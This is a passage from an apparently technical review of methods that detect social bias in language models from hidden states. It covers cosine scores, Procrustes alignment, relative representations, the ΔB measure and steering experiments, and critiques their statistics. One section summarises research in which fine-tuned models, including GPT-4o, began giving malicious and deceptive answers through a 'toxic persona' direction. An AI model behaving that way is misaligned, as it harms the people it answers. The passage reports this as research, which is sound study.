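Across all 28 occupations, the two coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. They had the same sign for 19 occupations in Llama and 24 in Mistral, compared with 14 expected by chance. An auditor who relied on the projections in Llama would find the bias against female pastors, miss most of the bias against male nurses, and suspect a bias for professors）that hardly appears in the answers.

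The errors may come partly from the direction. Language models also treat names differently depending on their frequency and number of tokens, and the projection could reflect either. The coefficients are also based on different outputs, and a probability can fall without changing which occupation ranks first. An and colleagues conclude that the relation is too noisy for reliable bias detection. Their data still show a moderate link between a direction derived from ordinary gendered words and a task with no questions about gender.

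### Cosines between texts in the semantic leakage study

*Guilt by Association* studies semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant concept in a prompt influences the answer. For example, "Henry likes koalas" may affect a model's answer about Michael's favourite food. The study measures gendered output from nine models and uses separate encoders to compute cosines between the concept and the generated text. It does not offer another test of the correlation, because these cosines contain no information about the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

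Its gender experiment compared sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with neutral controls. In four base models, engaging with a stereotyped concept, such as by shopping at the store, raised the log-odds of the stereotyped pronoun by 0.81 on average. Only encountering the concept, such as by walking past the store, raised them by 0.66, which nearly doubles the odds.

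Cosines from GloVe word vectors, also reported in the study, do predict the direction of these shifts for most concepts. The researchers labelled 124 concepts as female or male and checked the labels against a WEAT-type score from GloVe, which agreed in every case. The sign of the score therefore matched the direction of the average pronoun shift for 111 concepts when the person engaged with the concept and for 119 when the person only encountered it. But the researchers chose concepts with well-known stereotypes, and GloVe is not part of the models they tested, so the agreement probably reflects stereotypes common to much written English.

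The experiment also suggests that a high text-by-text correlation may not show that the model has attributed a gender to the person in the text. After "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", the mention of the store may shift both the last hidden state and the next pronoun toward female.

### From texts to models

Even a perfect correlation across texts does not show that a model with larger projections is more biased than another. Consider three texts in each of two models:

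| | Projections | Disparity scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −20, 0, 20 | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 1 |
| Model B | −2, 0, 2 | −0.8, 0, 0.8 | 1 |

Within each model, the projection ranks the texts in exact order of their disparity scores. It ranks the two models in the wrong order, however, because A's projections are ten times as large as the other model's while its disparity scores are one-eighth the size. Using cosines would remove differences in the length of the hidden states, but the same angle could still correspond to a different probability in each model.

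The correlation itself is not a measure of bias either. Across the eight models Cyberey and colleagues tested, r for the weighted method has a correlation of 0.47 with the drop in the bias score when the gender component is removed. This is below the roughly 0.71 needed for statistical significance with eight data points, so it does not establish their suggestion that models with a higher r benefit more from the removal. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo both had an r of 0.98 and an initial bias score of 0.65, but removing the component lowered the score to 0.32 in Llama and 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo.

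## Comparisons between existing models

Cosine similarity does not depend on the magnitude of a model's hidden states, so it seems convenient for comparing models. Researchers have used it to compare a chat model with its base model and to compare models from different companies, two uses that raise different problems.

### Gender and race vectors in Llama 2

In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Dawn Lu and Nina Rimsky compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat with its base model, which was trained only to predict text. Meta trained the Chat version further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kinds of answers people prefer.

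Lu and Rimsky took stereotypes about gender, race and religion from StereoSet and added gender examples generated with GPT-4. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question with a stereotype and its opposite as answers A and B. For each kind of bias, they computed one vector as the difference in means between the two kinds of answer.

The gender and race vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the Chat model, and it stayed fairly stable across layers. In the base model, it was lower and tended to fall in later layers. The race-religion and gender-religion pairs showed the same pattern. In the middle and late layers, all three bias vectors had a negative cosine similarity with the Chat model's refusal vector, and the gender vector's was the least negative.

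Lu and Rimsky suggest that RLHF led the model to associate different biases more closely with one another. If so, the model may have lost some of the distinctions between them and grouped them all together as topics to refuse.

The cosine between a model's gender and race vectors can rise even if the model still distinguishes gender from race. Suppose the base model's gender vector is (1, 0, 0) and its race vector is (0, 1, 0), so their cosine is 0. If training adds 2 to the third entry of both, they become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and their cosine is 0.8. The first two entries still separate gender from race, and the cosine rose only because both vectors gained the same large third entry.

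Refusal is one candidate for such a component, since RLHF taught the Chat model to avoid stereotyped answers of every kind. If two bias vectors have cosines a and b with the refusal vector and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is ab. Refusal alone could produce a cosine of 0.8 if a and b were both about −0.9, but only 0.25 if both were −0.5. Removing each vector's projection on the refusal vector and recalculating the cosine would show how much similarity is left.

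The question format may also explain the gap between the two Llama 2 models. If the stereotyped answer is A more often than B, part of every bias vector is the difference between the two letters. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, in which a classifier that seemed to detect biased prompts turned out to detect an added instruction. Both Llama 2 models saw the same questions, so the format explains the gap only if it affects the Chat model's hidden states more, which is plausible for a model trained to answer questions.

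Under either reading, a cosine of 0.8 is compatible with the Chat model being more biased than the base model or less.

### Race in Llama 3

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3 with the aligned versions, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and avoid harm. It measured both hidden states and output bias, but did not use cosines.

Their implicit prompts asked a model to assign the words "black" and "white" to a pair of words such as "walkman" and "grenade". The bias rate is the share of answers that pair "black" with the negative word, and random assignment would give 50%. Their explicit prompts asked the model whether it agreed with a statement of the same association. An unbiased model should almost never agree.

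To examine the hidden states, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They took the hidden state of "black" or "white" from an association prompt and used it to replace the hidden state of a neutral word in a new question. The question asked whether that word referred to race or color. Their race-blind score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over the layers. A positive score means the hidden state represents color more than race.

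| Measure | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias rate, explicit prompts (70B) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Bias rate, implicit prompts (70B) | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Race-blind score, implicit prompts (8B) | −0.022 | 0.188 |

The aligned model represented race more weakly than the other model on the ambiguous prompts, but had a higher bias rate. An auditor who used the strength of the race representation as a bias score would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order on these prompts, though in the correct order on the explicit ones.

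Sun and colleagues think the aligned model's safety training has no effect when the model does not represent a prompt as being about race. Two experiments on the aligned 8-billion-parameter model support this. Replacing the hidden states of "black" and "white" with those from the text "Race: black and white" lowered the implicit bias rate from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the early layers on 431 examples that treat the two words as racial terms lowered it to 42.3% and reduced the share of biased answers on BBQ questions about race from 46.5% to 26.4%.

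It is less clear that the 91.4% reflects bias against Black people. When Sun and colleagues told the model to consider the words purely as colors, the rate was 93.6%, so many of the answers may express an association between a dark color and danger. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the rate was 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. They count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, and the result depends on accepting that definition. They also took the bias rates in the table from the larger models and the race-blind scores from the smaller ones.

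### Why two models need a shared coordinate system

Lu and Rimsky calculated each cosine within one model and then compared the numbers. A researcher might instead want to know whether the gender direction in one model is the same as in another. If the models' hidden states have different numbers of entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the dot product of the two directions is undefined.

Even when their vectors have the same number of entries, two separately trained models may represent the same information in different entries, so multiplying the tenth entry of one vector by the tenth entry of the other is meaningless. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), a search for each hidden state's counterpart in another model succeeded 0.2% of the time using the raw coordinates and 88.7% of the time after a single rotation of one model's space. The mean cosine of 0.01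 that Huang and colleagues report between bias directions in Llama and Qwen is therefore no evidence that the two models represent bias differently.

However, the entries are not completely arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each entry of one model to the most strongly correlated entry of another and tested the matches on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own entries and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. It does not make the raw cosine reliable, because the raw cosine compares entries in their stored order without matching them first.

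The rotation that made the search succeed comes from a method called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. A researcher runs the same texts, or texts that correspond to each other, through both models and puts the hidden states in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per text. The method then finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖²

which is the sum of the squared distances between matching rows. *Double Trouble* (2026), which applies it to bilingual models, notes that it leaves the distances and angles within each model unchanged.

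Suppose two texts have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A, and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in model B. Rotating A's space 90 degrees counterclockwise makes its hidden states match B's. If the gender direction is (1, 1) in A and (−1, 1) in B, the cosine between the two directions is 0 before the rotation. The rotation turns A's direction into (−1, 1), so the cosine becomes 1.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) states that fitting a rotation between two spaces requires the same number of dimensions in both, paired examples, and a linear relation between the spaces. Researchers can avoid this step by using relative representations, which describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts.

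### Bias directions in AI judges

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used Procrustes alignment to compare three models acting as judges, which score other models' answers from 1 to 10. A judge is biased in their sense if its score changes when they alter something irrelevant to the answer's quality. They compared directions for three such changes:

- a note that most earlier reviewers disliked the answer ("bandwagon")
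- a note that someone has carefully revised it ("refinement")
- markers that its claims lack citations ("authority")

None of these is a social bias. The study did vary the answer's stated author, but not in this comparison. The unfavourable version attributed the answer to "a known extremist", which is also a poor proxy for bias against a social group.

The judges' hidden states have 4,096, 5,120 and 3,840 entries. Xu and colleagues first reduced all of them to 1,024 with a separate random projection for each model, which roughly preserves angles. They then ran 500 questions through the three models and used repeated Procrustes alignment to rotate the hidden states into a common space. Finally, they moved each model's bias directions from layer 25 into that space, chose the signs that made the directions agree best, and calculated the cosines:

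| Bias | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Bandwagon | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Authority | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the directions transfer partially between models. They point out that cosines between random vectors in this space have a standard deviation of only 0.031, and that repeated estimates of a direction within one model had cosines above 0.91.

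A stricter baseline than either number would be the cosine between Llama's bandwagon direction and Qwen's authority direction. This comparison would be better because unrelated directions can have far larger cosines than random vectors, as the shuffled sycophancy pairs showed. If that cosine were also about 0.5, the values in the table would show only that the judges share a general direction for suspicious-looking answers.

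The upper limit may also be well below 0.91. Within Llama-3.1-8B, directions found by averaging differences and directions found by training a classifier had cosines of only 0.55 to 0.65 for the same kind of bias. Two models analysed with the same method therefore agreed almost as well as these two methods did within one model.

The alignment probably lowers the cosines. With 500 questions in 1,024 dimensions, the data determine the rotation only in the directions the questions cover, and the rest is arbitrary. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) had the same problem with 750 claims in at least 3,072 dimensions, but there the arbitrary directions accounted for at most 1.7% of a new hidden state. A bias direction could lie further outside the covered directions than an ordinary hidden state does. Running two copies of the same judge through the whole procedure, each with its own random projection,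 would show how high a cosine the procedure can produce.

Even a perfect alignment would show only that two judges represent a bias in the same direction, not which of them is more biased.

### An audit of models for job recommendation

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compares six embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Recruitment systems use such models to match CVs with jobs. Four of the models were fine-tuned versions of E5 models. Two of these were trained to classify pairs of documents as relevant or irrelevant ("binary"), and the other two to reproduce the output of another model (knowledge distillation, or "KD").

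Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between women's and men's biographies within each of the 28 professions in Bias in Bios, and treated a higher value as less bias. On StereoSet, the score was the cosine similarity between a context and its stereotyped completion minus the similarity between the context and its anti-stereotyped completion, so a positive value means a preference for the stereotype.

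| Model | Bias in Bios (higher = less bias) | StereoSet, profession | StereoSet, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | 0.0018 | −0.0017 |
| E5-Base-Binary | 0.764 | −0.0002 | 0.0142 |
| E5-Large-Binary | 0.719 | −0.0015 | 0.0064 |
| E5-Base-KD | 0.599 | 0.0129 | 0.0132 |
| E5-Large-KD | 0.585 | 0.0066 | 0.0025 |
| LaBSE | 0.383 | 0.0037 | 0.0017 |

The six models ranked differently on Bias in Bios and StereoSet. The rank correlation between their bias on the two tests was 0.54 for profession, −0.09 for gender, −0.66 for race and 0.09 for religion. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so even the profession result is not firm evidence of agreement. E5-Base-Binary was the second least biased model on Bias in Bios but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

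Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias. E5-Base-KD scored lower than E5-Base on Bias in Bios in all 28 professions, and both distilled models significantly preferred stereotypes about professions on StereoSet. The result for race was the opposite, with E5-Base-KD scoring −0.0004 and E5-Base scoring 0.0094.

The difference between the distilled and original models on Bias in Bios also became unstable, and sometimes changed sign, when Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the main principal components. A lower cosine between women's and men's biographies may mean only that a model spreads all biographies further apart, including those of two women. This could also explain LaBSE's low score, which Yadav warns against comparing with the E5 scores.

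A comparison with biographies of the same gender would help. If every vector has length 1, the average cosine between women's and men's biographies equals f̄ · m̄, where f̄ and m̄ are the average vectors of the two groups. Subtracting this from the average cosine within the groups, counting each biography's cosine with itself, gives

(f̄ · f̄ + m̄ · m̄)/2 − f̄ · m̄ = ½‖f̄ − m̄‖²

This is half the squared distance between the two groups' mean vectors, so it is zero when the means are equal, however spread out the biographies are.

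The audit also shows that a cosine comparison can easily look more certain than it is. An early version of the analysis treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation, which gave up to about 290 million pairs for a single profession. As a result, a difference of 0.0046 between two models had a p-value of practically zero. But the pairs are not independent, because each biography appears in thousands of them. Yadav corrected this by comparing the models across the 28 professions instead.

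### When the cosine is the output

Unlike a chat model, a retrieval system that ranks by cosine has almost no steps between its vectors and its output. It computes a vector q for the job advertisement and a vector x for each CV, then sorts the CVs by cos(q, x). If two CVs are identical except for signs of gender, and all vectors have length 1, the difference between their scores is

q · (x_woman − x_man)

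The job vector q serves as the decision direction w in a linear readout. The system ranks candidates by raw cosine, so that is the cosine to measure, even if a component shared by all texts dominates it. Cosines computed after subtracting the average vector would describe a different system.

The cosine has to be between a CV and a job, however, and the Bias in Bios score compares people with each other. Suppose the job vector is (1, 0):

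| Woman's CV | Man's CV | Cosine between the CVs | Woman's cosine with the job | Man's cosine with the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.44) | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The Bias in Bios score indicates far more bias in the first pair of CVs than in the second, whose representations are almost parallel. Yet the two candidates in the first pair tie, while the man ranks higher in the second.

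The StereoSet score is closer to what a retrieval system does, because it compares a context's similarity to two candidate texts. Its size is still hard to interpret. A difference of 0.0129, the largest profession score in the audit, could move a CV past dozens of others or none, depending on how close together their cosines are. Yadav did not measure rankings, and a real system may also filter or re-rank the candidates after ranking them by similarity. Changing only the gender markers in real CVs and recording how many places each CV moves would measure the output bias directly.

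## An experiment that raised bias in steps by fine-tuning

In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński and colleagues (2026) made each of three models more biased in steps, rather than comparing existing models, and checked whether its hidden states changed along with its outputs. The two changes were significantly correlated in 15 of 18 settings. This is the most direct evidence that the geometry of hidden states changes as output becomes more biased. However, they raised bias by training on many kinds of harmful text, so the changes in hidden states may reflect harmfulness in general.

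### Describing a sentence by its similarity to anchors

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a sentence's hidden states before and after it may not share the same coordinates. Jeliński and colleagues avoid comparing them directly by using relative representations, a method that Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. The researcher chooses a fixed set of anchor sentences, runs them through each model, and replaces the hidden state of any other sentence x with a list of its cosines with the anchors:

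r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

With 1,000 anchors, every sentence becomes a list of 1,000 numbers, whatever the size of the model's hidden states. In both models, the seventh number is the sentence's similarity to the seventh anchor, so the two lists are comparable. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling all of a model's hidden states leaves the list unchanged.

Moschella and colleagues tried this on about 20,000 English words in two sets of embeddings, fastText and word2vec. A word's two raw vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. After conversion with 300 anchors, the average was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself.

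The list does change if training adds the same vector to every hidden state. Moschella and colleagues expect normalisation inside the network to keep the vectors centred. This is doubtful for language models, because Holmström and colleagues found a large shared component in these models' hidden states.

### The bias shift, ΔB

Jeliński and colleagues use relative representations to measure whether sentences about a social group lie closer to positive or to negative sentences. Take two anchors and one sentence of each kind, and let the score be the group sentence's distance from the negative sentence minus its distance from the positive one:

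| | Reference model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Group sentence | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Positive sentence | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.4) |
| Negative sentence | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Distance from negative | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Distance from positive | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Score | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The bias shift ΔB is the new score minus the old one, here −0.4. A negative ΔB means the group has moved towards the negative sentences. If ΔB tracks output bias, the two should be negatively correlated.

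The group sentence's first coordinate is its cosine with an anchor. It fell from 0.6 to 0.4, which could have happened because fine-tuning moved the group sentence, the anchor, or both. ΔB does not show which.

The measurement uses 50 neutral sentences for each group, such as one saying that its members go to the park. It compares them with 100 positive sentences about subjects such as joy and love, and 100 negative sentences about subjects such as shame and pain. Each sentence's vector is the average of its tokens' hidden states in the last layer. The 1,000 anchors are neutral sentences that mention the same social groups.

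ΔB is computed from cosines, but it is therefore not itself the cosine between a group direction and a pleasantness direction. The comparison with SEAT, the sentence version of WEAT, is more informative about plain cosine scores.

### From harmless to harmful in seven steps

The three models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two sets of 8,000 examples. One set contained only harmless examples from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and answers that Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built in *WildGuard* to train safety filters. The other was half harmful WildGuardMix examples and half synthetic examples.

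They then produced five intermediate models by averaging the weights of the two fine-tuned ones in ratios from 90/10 to 10/90. This gave seven versions, or checkpoints, of each model. They repeated the procedure with LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Three tests measured the outputs:

- **WildGuardMix:** the share of harmful answers to prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. The test set has only 76 such prompts, which ChatGPT sorted into nine topics, so each topic has about eight on average.
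- **DecodingTrust:** how often the model agrees with a derogatory statement about a group. The test comes from *DecodingTrust* (2023) and inserts 24 groups into 48 sentence templates.
- **ToxiGen:** the share of toxic statements when the model continues a list of hateful sentences about a group.

All three tests measure how much hostile text a model produces about each group, not the difference between groups, which is how social bias is usually defined. A model that agreed with every insult about every group would get the maximum score on DecodingTrust, even though it treated all groups alike. The differences between groups can also contradict the stereotype. *DecodingTrust* reports that GPT-4, under an ordinary prompt, agreed 35% of the time that men have HIV and 17% of the time that women do, but never agreed with the same statement about homosexuals.

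### Results in 18 settings

The table shows the Pearson correlation r between ΔB and the change in each output score. The AUC is for detecting output score increases of more than 0.1 on WildGuardMix and DecodingTrust and more than 0.03 on ToxiGen. Asterisks mark the three correlations that were not significant.

| Output test | Model | r, full fine-tuning | r, LoRA | AUC, full fine-tuning | AUC, LoRA |
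|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Mistral | −0.67 | −0.61 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| | Llama | −0.68 | −0.65 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | Gemma | −0.37 | −0.04* | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| DecodingTrust | Mistral | −0.82 | −0.77 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| | Llama | −0.84 | −0.75 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| | Gemma | −0.34 | −0.14* | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| ToxiGen | Mistral | −0.19* | −0.43 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| | Llama | −0.62 | −0.50 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
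| | Gemma | −0.31 | −0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Every correlation has the expected sign, unlike the mixed and null results for word embeddings and early language models. All the strong correlations come from Llama and Mistral. Gemma's are much weaker, and under LoRA they are close to zero on two of the three tests. Jeliński and colleagues suggest that Gemma's tokenisation or the geometry of its last layer may contribute, but tested neither explanation. Gemma is also about half the size of the other two models.

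A ceiling effect may explain Mistral's weak result on ToxiGen. Under full fine-tuning, its more harmful checkpoints all scored near the test's maximum for toxicity, which left little variation for ΔB to predict.

A stronger correlation does not always come with a higher AUC. On DecodingTrust, Mistral's correlation was slightly stronger with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, but its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.99 for LoRA. The AUC depends only on how ΔB ranks cases on either side of the cutoff, while the correlation depends on the size of every change. A good result on either measure does not mean that ΔB can accurately estimate how much bias has increased. For Llama after full fine-tuning, a straight-line prediction of the WildGuardMix score from ΔB was off by 0.12 on average, more than the 0.1 that counts as an increase.

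Jeliński and colleagues also repeated Llama's fine-tuning with three random seeds. The average ΔB was 0.291 after harmless training and −0.051 after harmful training, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between seeds, so the gap is far too large to be training noise. The reference model has a ΔB of 0 by definition, which means most of the gap comes from the harmless checkpoint's strong move towards the positive sentences. The harmful checkpoint hardly moved, so an auditor who expected harmful training to produce a clearly negative value would have missed it. The cutoff for a warning has to come from models with known output bias, and another model family may need a different one.

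Detection was not very sensitive to wording. Llama's AUC on WildGuardMix ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 across six versions of the positive and negative sentences, and from 0.89 to 0.91 across six versions of the group sentences. The values for particular groups could still change with wording, because AUC measures only how well ΔB separates the checkpoints.

### Comparison with SEAT, Procrustes alignment and CKA

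Jeliński and colleagues compared ΔB with three other measures on the fully fine-tuned Llama checkpoints. SEAT measured the same associations with ordinary cosines between hidden states. "Procrustes-SEAT" first rotated the fine-tuned model's hidden states to fit the reference model's, then compared the group sentences from one model with the positive and negative sentences from the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how a set of texts is arranged in two models, and 1 − CKA measures how much the arrangement has changed, but not the direction of the change.

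| Measure | WildGuardMix AUC | WildGuardMix r | DecodingTrust AUC | DecodingTrust r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔB | 0.964 | −0.68 | 0.949 | −0.84 |
| SEAT | 0.778 | −0.45 | 0.753 | −0.45 |
| Procrustes-SEAT | 0.567 | −0.11 | 0.513 | 0.05 |
| 1 − CKA | 0.864 | 0.67 (size only) | 0.753 | 0.54 (size only) |

The plain cosine score correlated only moderately with output bias, even in a model where ΔB did well. Procrustes-SEAT performed close to chance. A rotation cannot correct stretching of the space, and any mismatch that remains makes a score that compares sentences across two models less accurate. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of rotation to compare AI judges from different companies, whose hidden states probably differ more.

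On WildGuardMix, CKA's correlation was almost as strong as ΔB's, even though CKA measures only how far the hidden states moved and not whether associations are positive or negative. That test therefore gives little evidence that the direction of the movement matters. DecodingTrust gives better evidence, because ΔB had a clear advantage there.

Llama's AUCs are higher in this comparison than in the main results, at 0.964 instead of 0.89 on WildGuardMix and 0.949 instead of 0.91 on DecodingTrust. The most likely cause is a different cutoff for what counts as an increase in bias. Changing the cutoff changes the AUC but not the correlation, and the correlations are identical in both places, which suggests that the underlying data are the same. Both sets of results also use the same model and layer, Llama's layer 32, which is its last. The averaging method doesn't explain the difference either,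 because the appendix reports 0.964 for the default average over tokens, and the same method gives 0.892 in the tests of sentence wording. ΔB had a higher AUC than the other three measures at every cutoff tested. The lower figures are the ones to compare with Mistral and Gemma.

SEAT and ΔB both start from cosines within a single model, so why does ΔB do better? Some algebra suggests a reason. Scale every hidden state to length 1 and let A be the matrix with one anchor in each row. The relative representation of a sentence h is then Ah, and the dot product of two such representations is

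(Ah) · (Ap) = hᵀ(AᵀA)p

SEAT uses h · p, which treats all directions equally. The matrix AᵀA gives more weight to directions in which the anchors have large components. Park and colleagues' causal inner product weights directions in roughly the opposite way. The choice of anchors therefore determines which differences between sentences count most. This fits the finding that neutral sentences about the same social groups worked best as anchors, slightly better than single words and samples from general instruction datasets.

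### How many independent observations?

Each point in these correlations is one group or topic in one checkpoint. Seven checkpoints and nine topics give 63 points for WildGuardMix, and DecodingTrust's 24 groups would give 168. The p-values appear to have been calculated as if these points were independent. For Mistral on ToxiGen, a correlation of −0.19 gives the reported p-value of 0.14 only with about 60 independent observations.

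They are not independent, because all the groups in a checkpoint share the same weights. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case: if scores within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation. For less extreme cases, *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much clustering inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

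Here m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With nine topics per checkpoint and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5, so 63 observations are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. With 24 groups per checkpoint, the design effect is 12.5, and 168 observations are also equivalent to about 13. A correlation must then reach about 0.55 to be significant. Nine of the 18 correlations reach this threshold: all eight for Llama and Mistral on WildGuardMix and DecodingTrust, and the one on ToxiGen for Llama with full fine-tuning. SEAT's correlation, −0.45, is below the threshold in size. This is only a rough guide, because the value of ρ is an assumption and the exact correction for a correlation depends on clustering in both measures.

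A common remedy is to resample whole clusters instead of single observations, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Seven clusters are too few for this to work well. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 for a related method of correcting standard errors, and notes that with 11 to 20 models, the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test rises to 8–12%. The seven checkpoints are also not independent, since five are blends of the other two. Any two properties that differ between the endpoints and change steadily in between will correlate across the blends, whether or not they are related.

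Pooling the checkpoints can also hide errors about particular groups. Consider these invented results:

| Checkpoint | ΔB, group 1 | ΔB, group 2 | Output score, group 1 | Output score, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Half and half | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Harmful | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Across the six pairs of values, the correlation is −0.99. But within every checkpoint, the model produces more hostile text about group 2, even though ΔB is more favourable to that group. Someone using ΔB would identify the most harmful checkpoint but be wrong about which group it treats worse. Subtracting each checkpoint's average from both measures before correlating them would show whether ΔB also tracks differences between groups. Jeliński and colleagues cite ToxiGen as evidence at the level of individual groups, but the ToxiGen correlations also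 pool all seven checkpoints.

### Social bias or general harmfulness

By Rao and colleagues' figures, WildGuardMix has about 43,000 synthetic harmful training prompts, of which only about 6,300, or 15%, concern stereotypes and discrimination. The rest cover subjects such as fraud, cyberattacks and violence. If the fine-tuning sample from it had a similar mix, the models learned many kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and ΔB may reflect any of them.

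In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) show how this could happen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about narrow subjects such as car maintenance, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Among 2.1 million directions in the hidden states, they found one that was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them give fewer such answers.

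If harmful training strengthens a similar "toxic persona" in Llama, sentences about every group might move towards the negative sentences. Output scores would rise too, since all three tests count hostile text. ΔB would then predict the scores without measuring any difference in how the model treats social groups. Calculating ΔB for sentences about furniture or the weather would test this. If ΔB fell as much for those as for sentences about people, the shift would not be specific to social groups.

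A stronger test would use models in which bias and other harms change separately. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on harmless conversations, producing 235 versions. Improvements in safety did not reliably carry over to fairness on BBQ, so the two can change separately even in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models whose rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, although every training example was appropriate in its original context. If ΔB also fell for women in those models, harmful training text could not explain the fall.

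The EMERGE benchmark, which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, already provides much of the design this experiment needs. It scores discrimination separately from seven other behaviours, such as deception and dangerous content, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, a control model was trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. Calculating ΔB for these models would show whether it tracks discrimination or the overall rate of misalignment. EMERGE also measures loss of ability, which matters because fine-tuning can change hidden states by damaging a model.

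### ΔB as a training target

ΔB takes about three minutes to calculate, compared with 9 to 14 minutes for the WildGuardMix test and up to 156 minutes for DecodingTrust. This is fast enough to check a model repeatedly during fine-tuning, and Jeliński and colleagues suggest using ΔB to decide when to stop. They tested only English sentences and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they do not know whether the relation holds for larger models or for fine-tuning that was not designed to be harmful.

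They also warn that a model trained to keep ΔB small may not be less biased in its outputs. Training could restore the average position of 50 template sentences per group without changing the model's answers to real questions, much as removing a gender direction from word embeddings left most of the gender information in place. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds mixed results. Internal and output bias were weakly linked after fine-tuning, but more strongly linked when researchers adapted a model through prompts. Once developers train a model to keep ΔB small, the past correlation between ΔB and output bias is no longer a reason to trust the measure, and they would have to measure the outputs again.

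## Experiments that move hidden states along a bias direction

A representation score and biased output can correlate because both depend on something else, such as a general tone of hostility or the facts about who has a given name. An intervention rules this out. The researcher runs the model twice on the same prompt, shifting the hidden state along a direction in one run and letting the remaining layers run as usual. Nothing else differs between the runs, so the shift must have caused any change in the decision.

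If moving a hidden state along a bias direction changes a model's decision, the decision can depend on that direction. It may not do so in ordinary use, because real prompts may never move the hidden state that far. In a hiring task, Fuentes and Mueller found that adding their expertise direction noticeably changed how often the models hired applicants, yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between racial and gender groups. A steering experiment therefore also needs to report how large the shift is compared with real differences between groups, and what effect an unrelated shift of the same size would have had.

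### Mortgage applications with different names

In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested mortgage decisions by Gemma-3-12B, an instruction-tuned model with 48 layers. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. The model could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

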